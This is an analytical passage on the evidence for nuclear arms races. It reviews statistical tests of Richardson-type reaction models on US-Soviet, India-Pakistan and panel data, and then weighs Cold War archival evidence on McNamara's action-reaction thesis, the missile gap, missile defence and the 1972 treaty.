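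Soviet spending was even harder to measure because the Soviet Union kept its real budget secret. In *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) relied on American estimates of what Soviet weapons would have cost to build in the United States. They argue that errors in these estimates matter less than one might think, since American officials used the same estimates to plan their own forces. But the series comes from intelligence documents of 1964, 1969 and 1978, and an official planning a budget in 1970 could not have seen what analysts wrote in 1978 about that year.

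Researchers also have to choose a lag, which is how long a reaction may take. A government may need a year to notice a new missile and ten to deploy its own. Trying several lags is reasonable, but it makes false positives more likely. Someone who tries five lags on two measures of arms has run ten tests. If the tests were independent and no reaction existed, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 percent level would still be about 40 percent. Smith warns that researchers can keep searching this way until a result confirms what they already believed.

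The series are also short. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, gives the example of a regression with six observations and four explanatory variables, which would not be statistically significant even if it explained 98 percent of the variation.

Rattinger also describes a bias that more data would not remove. Suppose half of a state's arms level carries over from one year to the next, and half of any error does too, as when a long war raises spending for several years. The standard method will then estimate the carry-over at 80 percent. This overstates how much the state's arms level depends on its own past, and it may distort the estimate of the state's reaction to its rival.

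### Two states that ignore each other

Better data would not remove the identification problem either. Suppose one state has 100 units of arms and another has 60. Each adds 5 percent a year because its armed services are influential enough to get the increase, and neither responds to the other. The table gives three explanations of the first state's buildup.

| Explanation | Effect of its own arms (−a) | Reaction to the rival (k) | Increase in year 1 | Increase in year 2 |
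|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic pressure only | +0.05 | 0 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Reaction without fatigue | 0 | 0.083 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Reaction with fatigue | −0.10 | 0.25 | 5 | 5.25 |

All three fit perfectly as long as both states continue to grow at 5 percent. A researcher who left the state's own arms out of the regression would conclude that the state was reacting to its rival with complete regularity.

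A change in one state's arms that had nothing to do with the other state would help distinguish between the explanations. If the second state suddenly bought 20 extra units because it had a new defence minister, the first state would not respond under the first explanation, but would add 5 extra units the following year under the third. Such events are rare, and it is hard to be sure a sudden increase had no foreign cause. If both states are arming against a third country, even their sudden changes will coincide.

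Kugler and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera that reanalyzed Richardson's data on the years before the Second World War. A model in which countries reacted to each other's spending and a model in which each budget grew from the previous one explained the data equally well.

### American and Soviet spending

Kugler and colleagues tested American and Soviet spending on offensive strategic nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1976, which should be the most favourable case. They assumed that each government responded to the rival's whole stock of these weapons, not just to its latest purchases, and that weapons lost value at a constant rate. These assumptions let them estimate the reaction from spending data alone.

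| Country | Effect of its own spending the year before | Effect of the rival's spending | Standard error of the rival's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.639 | −0.345 | 0.196 |
| Soviet Union | 0.933 | −0.057 | 0.059 |

An extra dollar of Soviet spending was associated with about 35 cents less American spending, whereas an arms race should produce an increase. However, neither country's reaction to the other was significantly different from zero, and lags of two to five years gave even weaker results. Kugler and colleagues concluded that the two countries were barely competing and that internal factors determined what they spent.

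That conclusion goes too far, because a state's spending last year does not measure domestic pressure. If the Soviet Union began a ten-year missile programme in response to an American one, each year's spending would closely resemble the last, and the regression would attribute most of the programme to Soviet momentum.

The Soviet estimate is also consistent with a strong reaction that builds up slowly. Given its standard error, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.05. At that value, if the United States permanently raised its spending by a dollar, Soviet spending would rise by only 5 cents in the first year. But with 93 percent of each increase carrying over to the next year, the total rise would eventually reach about 75 cents.

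Their figures on how much effort each country made suggest why the coefficients came out negative. The table gives spending on offensive strategic weapons.

| Years | Share of US defence budget | Share of Soviet defence budget | Share of US national product | Share of Soviet national product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 12.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 1956–60 | 17.7% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1961–65 | 13.4% | 13.2% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
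| 1966–70 | 5.9% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1971–75 | 6.8% | 12.7% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

The United States made its largest effort in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union made a comparable one, as a share of its defence budget, from the 1960s on. Kugler and colleagues counted a reaction only if it came within five years, reasoning that anything slower is not effective competition. But a state that starts far behind may need much longer to catch up, and its spending will then be high while the leader's is falling. The same pattern could also arise if the Soviet military establishment grew for internal reasons.

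They concluded that mutual deterrence was not taking place either, reasoning that deterrence requires each side to match the other. This doesn't follow, because a state with enough missiles on hidden submarines can deter an attack without responding to anything its rival builds.

Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, used a different method on twelve pairs of spending series that scholars commonly treat as arms races. In this method, one state's spending counts as a cause of another's if adding its past values improves a prediction based on the other's own past spending. In most cases, the two sides' spending was independent. In the rest, one side's spending helped predict the other's, but not in the way Richardson's equations require.

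The equations may have the wrong functional form. In *Arms Races*, Hamblin, Hout and colleagues (1977) tested them on seven arms races against a model in which the leader and the follower react differently. In that model, each equal addition to the leader's arms multiplies the follower's by the same factor, while the leader's arms are a power function of the follower's earlier effort, so a given percentage rise by the follower produces a fixed percentage rise by the leader. This model generally fitted better. But both models assume that the two sides react to each other, so a better fit for one is not evidence against domestic explanations. The better-fitting model will also tend to do well on any series that grows exponentially, whatever the cause.

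### Budgets, stockpiles and types of weapon

*Differential Paths to Parity* (Ward, 1984) examined the superpowers' military spending and weapons stocks from 1952 to 1978 and found that evidence of a race depends on which is measured. The budgets alone show no sign of a race, because the Soviet Union seems to increase its spending regardless of what the United States does. In the weapons stocks, however, it seems to be racing to catch up.

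A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose the United States keeps 1,000 missiles and only replaces old ones, while the Soviet Union starts with 200 and each year builds enough to close a fifth of the gap.

| Year | American missiles | Soviet missiles at the start of the year | New Soviet missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 160 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 360 | 128 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 488 | 102 |
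| 4 | 1,000 | 590 | 82 |

A regression on two countries' military budgets can miss one country's response to the other's weapons. Suppose the Soviet Union built every missile in response to the American stockpile, but American spending never changed. The regression would find no relationship between the budgets, because constant American spending could not explain any changes in Soviet spending.

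Totals can also hide how one side reacts to the other. In his doctoral thesis, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, Aboughoushe (1992) argued that an arms race consists of several smaller races, each between one weapon and the weapon meant to counter it. His model combined game theory, gradual adjustment of stocks and rational expectations, and he tested it on strategic warheads, the long-range weapons each side aimed at the other's homeland.

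| Warheads | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On land-based intercontinental missiles | 1960–71 | Strong interaction, but not symmetrical |
| On submarines | 1972–87 | An action-reaction race |
| Total, including bombers | 1967–84 | No interaction |

These results are compatible. If a state answers a rival's 100 new submarine warheads with 100 of its own and retires 100 old bombs in the same year, its total does not change. The two superpowers also changed the mix of weapons in their arsenals at different times, which would make any connection between the totals harder to detect.

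For each weapon, Aboughoushe chose the years when it dominated military planning. This is sensible, but it leaves only 12 annual observations for land-based missiles and 16 for submarines, and it gives the researcher more freedom to find a period that yields a positive result. The positive results are therefore better evidence that a reaction can occur without showing up in the totals than evidence of how strong the reaction was.

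The best measure for testing a theory that fear drives arms races would probably be how many of its own weapons each government thought would survive an attack, rather than military spending or total warheads. A rival's more accurate missile could reduce that number without adding to the warhead total, and could provoke a large response. No public series records these estimates from year to year.

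### Rivals who see each other coming

So far the tests have looked for a delay between one side's action and the other's response, but well-informed rivals may respond without delay. Suppose the Soviet government plans to spend 100, 120, 90 and 110 in successive years, with each year's figure unrelated to the last. American intelligence learns of each plan in advance, and the United States always spends half as much: 50, 60, 45 and 55. American spending depends entirely on Soviet spending, but last year's Soviet figure does not help predict this year's American figure.

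Same-year figures would move together perfectly, but this would not show which country was reacting to the other, or whether a third cause was moving both. If the United States anticipated a Soviet programme and began responding before it started, US spending would rise first, and a test based on timing would wrongly identify that spending as the cause.

McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, tried to allow for this. They predicted American and Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility and American national product, each from the past values of all these variables. The results were consistent with each state forming rational expectations of what the other would do. After an unexpected change, spending on both sides rose and fell in cycles, and the American cycle was shorter.

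Cycles of different lengths could by themselves explain some of the conflicting results from simpler regressions. In a hypothetical case where one country's budget cycle lasts 8 years and the other's lasts 12, budgets that peak together will be exactly out of step 12 years later. A researcher who studied only the years around the shared peak would find that the budgets moved together, while one who studied the later years would find that one rose as the other fell.

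A 1988 project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives another reason for weak results, which is that the two countries' overall military effort had stayed within a fairly narrow range. Unless one side makes a large, unexpected change, the data contain little information about how the other would respond.

Allowing for anticipation keeps the idea of reaction plausible but makes it hard to test with spending data alone. If a reaction can come before, during or after the action, almost any pattern of spending could be consistent with one. Testing the idea therefore requires separate evidence of what each government expected, such as its intelligence estimates at the time.

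### India and Pakistan

For some years India and Pakistan seemed to be the clearest example of Richardson's process. According to Smith, their military spending in constant dollars fitted a fairly stable action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries openly became nuclear powers with their tests of May 1998. Dunne and Smith present the analysis in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007) and conclude that both theory and evidence make it unlikely that the strength of such reactions stays constant over time.

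Other estimates conflict even for the years before 1998. Sheikh and Aslam (2015), in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?*, review earlier work by Hollist, by Deger and Sen, by Oren, and by Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, and add their own estimate.

| Estimate | Years | Pakistan's response to Indian spending | India's response to Pakistani spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollist (1977) | 1949–73 | Negative | Negative |
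| Deger and Sen (1990) | 1960–85 | Positive | Not significant |
| Oren (1994) | 1947–90 | Negative | Negative |
| Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (1999) | 1962–96 | Positive | Positive |
| Sheikh and Aslam | 1972–2010 | Positive | Positive |

Oren found that each country spent more when its rival behaved more aggressively, but less when its rival merely spent more. The governments may have feared their rivals mainly for their conduct, which a regression on budgets leaves out.

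Each country's spending may affect the other's in the same year, so an ordinary regression confuses the two effects. Sheikh and Aslam therefore used earlier spending to isolate the part of each change that the other country could not have caused. Both reaction coefficients were positive, as Richardson's model requires. For each extra dollar Pakistan had spent the year before, the change in its spending was about 20 cents lower, which they interpreted as fatigue.

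The estimated constants are harder to accept. The grievance term is positive for Pakistan but negative for India, which on Richardson's reading would mean that India is content with its relations with Pakistan. India's constant more likely reflects something the equation omits, such as its faster economic growth. The method also assumes that each year's errors are unrelated to earlier spending, which is doubtful when crises last for years.

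An estimate that covers 1972 to 2010 averages over the years before and after the nuclear tests, so a positive result does not show that the old pattern continued after them. The spending figures Sheikh and Aslam report suggest that it did not. India's average real spending was 52 percent higher in 2001–10 than in the 1990s, while Pakistan's was 13 percent lower.

Nuclear weapons may have given Pakistan another way to deter India, so it no longer had to follow Indian spending. That would fit the models in which a secure ability to retaliate weakens a country's reaction to its rival. But Pakistan's real military spending peaked in 1994, four years before the nuclear tests, and both countries had been working on nuclear weapons long before they tested them openly. Pakistan may equally have stopped following Indian spending because it ran short of money.

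India may have been paying more attention to China than to Pakistan. In annual data for South Asia, Indian and Chinese military spending are linked in both directions in the short run, while Indian spending affects Pakistani spending but not the reverse.

Several later estimates find a similar imbalance. Amir-ud-Din, Sajjad and Aziz (2020), in *Revisiting Arms Race between India and Pakistan*, conclude that Indian spending shapes Pakistani spending but that India does not respond specifically to Pakistan. Another estimate, for 1960 to 2020, finds no significant effect of Pakistan's defence burden on Indian spending, which instead rises with national income, population and wars. An asymmetry is plausible because India is much larger and has a second rival. By contrast, *Rivalry Dynamics*, which tests eight versions of Richardson's model on data for 1972 to 2020, reports that each country's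 spending rises with its opponent's.

Some researchers test only whether the two series stay together in the long run. Two series are cointegrated if each can drift almost anywhere but some combination of them keeps returning to the same level. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) reports cointegration in which increases and decreases have different effects. But budgets can stay together without an arms race. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some cointegration between the two countries' spending, but not the kind that Richardson's model implies. In later estimates with data up to 2020, an unexpected rise in either country's spending had no effect on the other's.

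None of these studies isolates nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, notes that scholars most often use military spending to judge whether India and Pakistan are in an arms race, because it is fairly easy to track over time. But military spending also covers soldiers, tanks and pensions, so a country could double its warheads while its military budget fell.

### Many countries at once

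A panel follows many countries over many years, so it provides far more data than two countries, which yield only one pair of observations a year. In a typical design, researchers predict each country's military spending from its income, its own past spending, and the spending of its enemies and allies. The coefficient on enemies' spending is then the average reaction across all the countries.

Spatial models do something similar but give every other country a weight, which might depend on distance or on a history of conflict. The choice of weights matters a great deal, since a model that weights by distance would give Canada the most weight in explaining American spending and might give the Soviet Union almost none.

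Countries can also change their spending together without reacting to one another. Suppose 30 countries each cut their budgets by 10 percent because the Cold War has ended. Each country's cut coincides with its neighbours' cuts, so a simple panel model would show a strong reaction. Researchers can subtract each year's average change to remove the effect of the common cause, but if the countries had been reacting to one another, this would remove part of that reaction as well.

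Dunne and Smith think panels can still be useful for estimating average effects, such as how much one country's increase in military spending costs others. But the average may not describe any particular pair of countries. If half the countries match 40 percent of their rivals' increases and the other half ignore them, the average reaction is 20 percent. Since only nine states have nuclear weapons, a panel of a hundred countries also mostly measures how governments buy conventional forces.

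More recent work has looked at geopolitical risk instead of the rival's budget. In data for 1993 to 2020, changes in risk helped to predict later military spending in seven countries, including India, the United States and Ukraine. In five, including Israel, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, spending helped to predict later risk. Russia is in both groups, which could happen if its own build-up raised tension that then led it to build more. These results suggest that at least some governments respond to threats, but a general measure of risk does not show whose weapons, if anyone's, they are responding to.

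Dunne and Smith add that no pair of countries is isolated from others. If a regression on India and Pakistan omits China, India's response to China can look like indifference to Pakistan, or like a reaction to Pakistan if Pakistan happens to be arming at the same time.

### What the games predict for the coefficient

Not all of the games predict a strong reaction coefficient, as the table shows, so a weak one would not count against them as a group.

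| Game or situation | What a state does when its rival builds more | Coefficient to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Builds, as it would have anyway | Zero |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, with restraint holding | Would retaliate, but never has to | None can be estimated |
| Stag hunt | Builds if it had expected restraint until then | Positive |
| Chicken | Holds back | Negative |
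| Baliga and Sjöström's contagion | Builds, like every other type | Zero |
| Missiles exposed to attack | Builds to replace the missiles it could lose | Positive |
| Missiles on submarines the rival cannot find | Nothing | Zero |

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the most familiar model of an arms race, predicts that neither state reacts to the other's arsenal. In the repeated version, the threat of retaliation may be the only thing preventing a race. But if the threat works, neither state's arsenal grows and the retaliation is never observed, so the data would look much like those of two states with no interest in each other.

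Greedy states can react as strongly as frightened ones, so a strong positive coefficient would not confirm that fear was at work. A failed regression does not refute Richardson's equations either, because the fault may lie with the exchange rate, the lag or the assumption of a linear relationship. Smith describes this as a general problem in science, which philosophers call the Duhem-Quine problem.

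Some researchers have tried to test the games more directly. Dunne and Smith describe a model for Greece and Turkey in which each country switches between high and low spending, much like a player choosing whether to build, with the probability of each switch estimated from the data. Researchers have applied various models to those two countries and found no clear evidence of a race, though even a clear result would not show what payoffs the countries faced.

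The results weaken the claim that each superpower promptly and consistently matched the other's spending. They provide much less evidence about slower reactions or reactions to particular weapons, and almost none about why either side built weapons. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou report that recent surveys describe arms race research as stalemated, particularly on Greece and Turkey, because motives are what make a mutual build-up an arms race, and they are hard to capture in data.

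## Archival evidence on who reacted to whom in the Cold War

Declassified records sometimes show what a government knew about its rival when it decided to build weapons, which spending totals cannot show. American records include intelligence estimates, budget memoranda and notes of meetings with the president. Far fewer Soviet records are open, so historians know more about what American officials feared than about what Soviet officials were responding to.

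### What McNamara claimed

*Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, made the idea of action-reaction famous. McNamara argued that the United States must always be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a society, even after a surprise attack on American forces. To be sure of that, planners had to assume the worst plausible case and, because new weapons take years to build, prepare for what the Soviet Union might have by the time they were ready. If the Soviet Union built less than planners feared, the United States would end up with more than it needed, and the Soviet Union would have a reason to catch up.

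McNamara's main example was his own record. In 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but could have built many more, so the United States enlarged its own forces in case it did. McNamara said that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal, and that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 missiles on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, over five times the 400 that McNamara thought would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

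He also had missile defence in mind. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and many in Washington wanted an American equivalent. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy American system would strongly motivate the Soviets to build enough missiles to cancel it out. Yet in the same speech he announced a "thin" system costing $5 billion, officially to stop a Chinese attack.

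Michael Krepon, in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), calls McNamara's speech deeply conflicted and points out that McNamara had once thought differently. In December 1962, McNamara advised President Kennedy to buy twice any reasonable estimate of the strategic forces required.

McNamara said that a build-up by either side "necessarily" triggers reactions on the other, whatever either side intends. His examples do not justify so general a claim, and a single large programme that drew no response would refute it. The weaker claim that fear of what the rival might build shaped some of the largest decisions is harder to dismiss.

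### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s American intelligence had seen a few new Soviet heavy bombers and knew that Soviet factories could build more. Analysts estimated how many those factories could produce and assumed the Soviet government would want that many. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, analysts made a similar forecast for intercontinental missiles. The table compares the forecasts in American national intelligence estimates with the actual Soviet forces.

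| Weapon | American forecast | Soviet force |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 500 to 800 around 1960, depending on the estimate (1956) | About 160 in October 1962 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 (early 1960) | Fewer than 10 in mid-1961, about 42 in October 1962 |

The United States built up its forces in response to the forecasts of Soviet strength. Congress added money for B-52 bombers in 1956, and the country eventually built 744 of them. The supposed missile gap helped speed up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programs. Photographs from spy planes and then satellites gradually corrected the forecasts, and by September 1961 the estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* records that Kennedy received estimates that year showing that the gap was a myth.

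This is the best American example of arming out of fear that a rival might be arming. It fits the stag hunt in one respect, since a high estimate of the chance that the rival was building made building look sensible. It fits badly in another, because a state that only wanted insurance should have cut its programmes sharply once it learned that the rival had held back. Kennedy's government eventually capped Minuteman at 1,000, but McNamara advised doubling the requirement more than a year after the missile gap had disappeared.

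The armed services interpreted the evidence differently. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the Air Force had misinterpreted the limited data, though not to mislead anyone, while he and the CIA saw no gap. The Air Force flew the bombers and would operate most of the missiles. The Army and Navy, which would have lost money to the Air Force, gave estimates below the consensus. Because the evidence was uncertain, each service could sincerely believe the estimate that suited its interests.

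In *Racing Forward?*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1976), who had opposed judging forces by missile gaps at the time, explains that American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States but greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. For 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. The Soviet Union had been building missiles in large numbers, but against different targets than the analysts expected. Khrushchev also tried to convince the world that his intercontinental force was larger than it was, which makes the American overestimate easier to excuse. His bluff probably did the Soviet Union considerable harm, because it encouraged the American build-up that left Soviet forces so far behind.

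### The Soviet build-up after 1962

Before the 1960s, the Soviet Union responded to American bombers mainly by trying to shoot them down. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), the Soviet Union spent more on air defences than on strategic offensive forces from 1945 until the early 1960s, and had no secure second strike until at least the mid-1960s. American planners who expected it to respond by copying their own forces misread it.

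In October 1961 the American government announced that it was well ahead in the nuclear arms race. Soviet leaders then knew that Washington had seen through their bluff, and that American missile numbers would rise for several years. In April 1962 the Soviet government approved development of the R-36, its main heavy missile of the period. This was six months before the Cuban missile crisis, the humiliation from which historians often date the Soviet build-up. The crisis probably strengthened the case for the build-up.

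According to Wohlstetter, the Soviet Union had roughly 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964–65. It added 380 launchers between autumn 1966 and autumn 1967, more than doubling its force. It then passed the United States and went on to build about half as many again.

The early part of this build-up fits a government that feared it could not retaliate. The later part is harder to explain that way, at least if Soviet planners were counting only land-based missiles. But the United States was ahead in other ways. The reference entry *Arms Control* notes that by 1972 the United States had opened a gap in warheads by putting several on each missile. A Soviet planner looking at warheads, bombers and submarines could still have believed that his country was catching up.

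Critics of the action-reaction model often repeat an observation by Harold Brown, US defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, that the Soviets built weapons whether the United States was building or cutting. Like the regressions on spending, this is evidence against the idea that the Soviet Union matched each year's American budget, but it is consistent with the Soviets still catching up with the American forces already in place.

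American restraint may even have contributed to the Soviet build-up. Richard Perle argued that by fixing the number of Minuteman silos at 1,000, McNamara gave Soviet designers a limited set of targets to plan against. If so, the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States, but in the opposite way from what McNamara had hoped.

### The Moscow defence, multiple warheads and the 1972 treaty

The missile defence around Moscow produced the clearest chain of moves in the records.

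| Date | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Is building defences around Moscow | Plans to put multiple warheads on Minuteman and to develop Poseidon, a new submarine missile |
| Late 1966 | | Acknowledges the Soviet defence publicly |
| June 1967 | Premier Kosygin hears McNamara's case against missile defences at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey | President Johnson and McNamara seek talks |
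| September 1967 | | Announces the thin defence |
| 1969 | Strategic arms talks begin | Strategic arms talks begin |
| 1970 | | Deploys its first missile with separately aimed warheads |
| 1972 | Signs the treaty limiting missile defences | Signs the treaty limiting missile defences |
| Mid-1970s | Deploys missiles with separately aimed warheads | |

A missile with many warheads can overwhelm a defence with few interceptors. One submarine with 16 missiles carrying ten warheads each could send 160 warheads at a city defended by 100 interceptors. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a Pentagon budget paper, set out a plan to hold Minuteman at 1,000 missiles, replace the older models with improved ones by 1972, and spend about $1.1 billion developing Poseidon. By 1966 the Pentagon was justifying a faster Poseidon programme as a hedge in case the Soviets built a full missile defence or put multiple warheads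 on their own large missiles.

This was a reaction to a possible future Soviet force, since the defence around Moscow was small. It also followed an established habit. Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy until 1964, wrote that the United States had answered stronger Soviet defences by adding to its strategic forces and making them better able to get through. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes a more direct response, Air Force plans to open a nuclear war with massive attacks on the anti-missile sites. The Moscow defence may therefore have increased the number of weapons aimed at the city.

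The two governments saw missile defences differently. McNamara told Kosygin at Glassboro that they were destabilising, and the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes the premier as bemused. Yet within five years the Soviet Union agreed to limit them by treaty. According to Unredacted, a powerful reason for Moscow to enter the talks was its wish to avoid a competition in defences that could worsen the race in offensive missiles. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), the strategist Colin Gray argues less generously that the treaty suited Soviet planners because it closed off a competition in which they were nearly a decade behind.

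Either way, the Soviet government was responding to what it expected the United States to build. On Gray's reading, it gave up little by signing the treaty, since it kept 100 interceptors around Moscow and avoided facing better American ones. But a government that fears losing an arms race has good reason to sign a treaty that stops it. The treaty also held for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

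The competition in offensive weapons continued after the treaty, although the treaty's supporters had expected it to ease. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, points out that the Soviet stockpile grew sharply after 1972. The accompanying agreement on offensive missiles did not limit multiple warheads, as Pavel Podvig notes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), so the Soviet Union could add warheads without breaking it. The United States was already adding them. The limits on defences had largely removed the original reason for American multiple warheads, but the programme continued because the warheads also allowed the United States to attack more targets.

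Gray tries to use this episode as evidence against the action-reaction model. American scientists had warned that if the United States deployed Safeguard, the successor to the thin system, the Soviets would build missiles to defeat it. The United States all but abandoned Safeguard, and the Soviets built such missiles anyway. Gray concludes that they were following their own plans for destroying American forces. But he also insists that a major weapon takes five to ten years or more to develop, which makes his conclusion much less secure. Missiles that appeared in the mid-1970s must have started development when a large American defence still looked likely.

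### The official history

In 1974 James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, commissioned a secret history of the arms competition up to 1972. The historian Ernest May, the political scientist John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe of RAND finished it in March 1981, at more than a thousand pages. They had wide access to classified American files, including the CIA's, and could draw on supporting studies such as *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). For Soviet decisions they had to rely partly on intelligence reports. The Pentagon released a heavily cut version in 1990 and more of the text in 2002.

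They asked how far each side's decisions were imitation, defence or enterprise (moves made for its own reasons). They concluded that neither country had developed its strategic forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other. They found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected every sweeping explanation, including action-reaction cycles, a fixed Soviet plan and the momentum of technology.

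Critics of action-reaction quote this verdict more often than the details, some of which are awkward for them. According to William Burr's summary of the early chapters, in a commentary published with Wampler (2009), Washington exaggerated Soviet power after the Second World War and discounted the enormous damage of the German invasion. Much of what Americans wrote about the threat reflected fear of what the Soviets might do more than evidence of what they were doing. May and his colleagues also thought that the American build-up of 1950–53 was not wholly defensive, since it was meant to impress everyone with American power.

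The exaggerated fear supports part of McNamara's account, and the wish to impress supports an explanation based on ambition. Burr thinks the history gives too little weight to Stalin's concerns about security, so it may understate fear on the Soviet side. The history's verdict that no single mechanism explains the arms race seems sound. It is less useful for deciding how much of a particular programme was a reaction to the other side, which one needs to know to test a model.

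### Wohlstetter's forecasts and budgets

Wohlstetter attacked the idea of a strategic arms race in two articles in 1974 and set out the evidence at length in a 1976 essay. He collected all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries gave Congress between 1962 and 1972 and that he could check against what the Soviets deployed. The middle of the forecast range was above the true figure only twice, and even the top of the range reached it only nine times.

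The forecasts of Soviet missile silos did not improve. Some of Wohlstetter's opponents, including Michael Nacht, thought they had because the predicted totals came closer to the real ones. Wohlstetter answered with a hypothetical forecaster who predicts 10 new launchers every year while the rival adds 100. In the first year, the forecast is 10 percent of the true total. By the tenth year, it is the 900 existing launchers plus 10, or 91 percent of the true total of 1,000, though the forecaster still predicts only a tenth of the new launchers. When Wohlstetter excluded the silos that officials already knew about, the forecasts averaged only about a third of the number the Soviets went on to build, and they got worse with time.

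He thought that officials were overcorrecting for the missile gap, and that many of them believed the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities. The theory of action and reaction may also have contributed. Officials reasoned that the United States did not need to act, because the Soviets knew it would respond if they tried to catch up and so would not try.

His other argument concerns American effort, which had mostly been falling.

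| American measure | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic budget, in 1976 dollars | $32.6 billion in 1952, $24–28 billion in the late 1950s and early 1960s | $7.7 billion in 1976 |
| Total explosive yield of strategic warheads | Peak about 2.5 times the 1972 level | Back to about the 1955 level by 1972 |
| Area the strategic force could destroy | Nearly twice the 1972 level in 1960 | Back to about the 1956 level by 1972 |
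| Strategic warheads, offensive and defensive | Peak in 1964, about 30 percent above 1972 | Back to about the 1960 level by 1972 |
| Offensive warheads only | 1958–60 level | About half as many again by 1972 |

Paul Warnke, who later ran the American arms control agency, replied that two countries running at different speeds could still be in a race. Wohlstetter answered that the two countries had been moving in opposite directions.

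The budget figures refute the common claim that American strategic spending kept spiralling, but they are weaker evidence on whether the earlier spending was part of a race. A government that has just bought 1,000 missiles can spend far less and remain well ahead. The only figure in the table that was rising, in the last row, was the one that worried a rival trying to protect its silos.

The forecasts are stronger evidence, because McNamara had blamed the race on American overestimates. After 1962 he was wrong about this for the numbers of missiles and bombers. But American errors do not show why the Soviets were building. If the Soviets were racing to catch up and American officials did not expect them to try, Soviet forces would have exceeded the forecasts.

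The New York Review of Books published a direct reply arguing that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the worst case in the estimates. Wohlstetter's count seems to settle the matter in his favour for launchers in the 1960s. The reply is more convincing if the comparison includes the missile gap and the quality of Soviet weapons, which Wohlstetter left out because it was hard to check. Podvig found that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were much less able to destroy American silos than Washington believed. American officials could therefore underestimate how many missiles the Soviets would build while overestimating what those missiles could do.

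### Gray and the 2021 study

Gray accepts that an arms race existed but thinks it involved little of the action and reaction that the phrase suggests. Soviet industry worked to five-year plans, and its planners wanted to keep weapons designers and factories fully employed. Soviet military effort grew by roughly 4 percent a year under Brezhnev, regardless of what the United States did. American military effort rose in surges, after the invasion of South Korea in 1950, during the missile gap and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

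He accepts that a large shift in American spending would eventually affect the Soviet total, and that Soviet engineers would look for ways to defeat a particular American weapon. But he denies that one major programme regularly produced another. He admits that almost no direct evidence existed about the motives behind individual Soviet programmes, so both he and his opponents had to infer motives from the weapons themselves. That should have made him more cautious about Soviet "autonomy", since a long effort to catch up could look just as steady.

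Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) extend the case to the present in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy. They reject the idea that the United States led the race, though they do not deny that the two countries influenced each other. They examined eight turning points in American policy since the late 1960s and interviewed more than a dozen former senior officials from both parties. They say they found no evidence that American restraint led other countries to hold back.

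There are several examples of other patterns. American air defences may have led the Soviets to put less effort into bombers. The United States removed the multiple warheads from its land-based missiles without Russia doing the same. NATO answered Soviet SS-20 missiles in Europe with new American ones, which led to the 1987 treaty that abolished both.

The institute supports modernising American nuclear forces and missile defences, and the study is meant to answer people who oppose those programmes because they might start an arms race. Two of the three who wrote it had been Pentagon officials. This background probably affected which question they asked, though it doesn't make their evidence wrong. Showing that the United States did not always move first is much easier than showing that its moves had little effect.

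Trachtenberg and colleagues start in the late 1960s, so they leave out the bomber and missile gaps and the American build-up of the early 1960s, which are the strongest cases for McNamara's view that the two sides armed in reaction to each other. Their interviewees were also well placed to explain American decisions but could only infer Soviet ones. One interviewee, the former official Franklin Miller, denied that the Russians react to the United States at all. His claim is hard to reconcile with the study's own account of the 1987 treaty, in which the Soviets gave up their missiles because of what the Americans had deployed.

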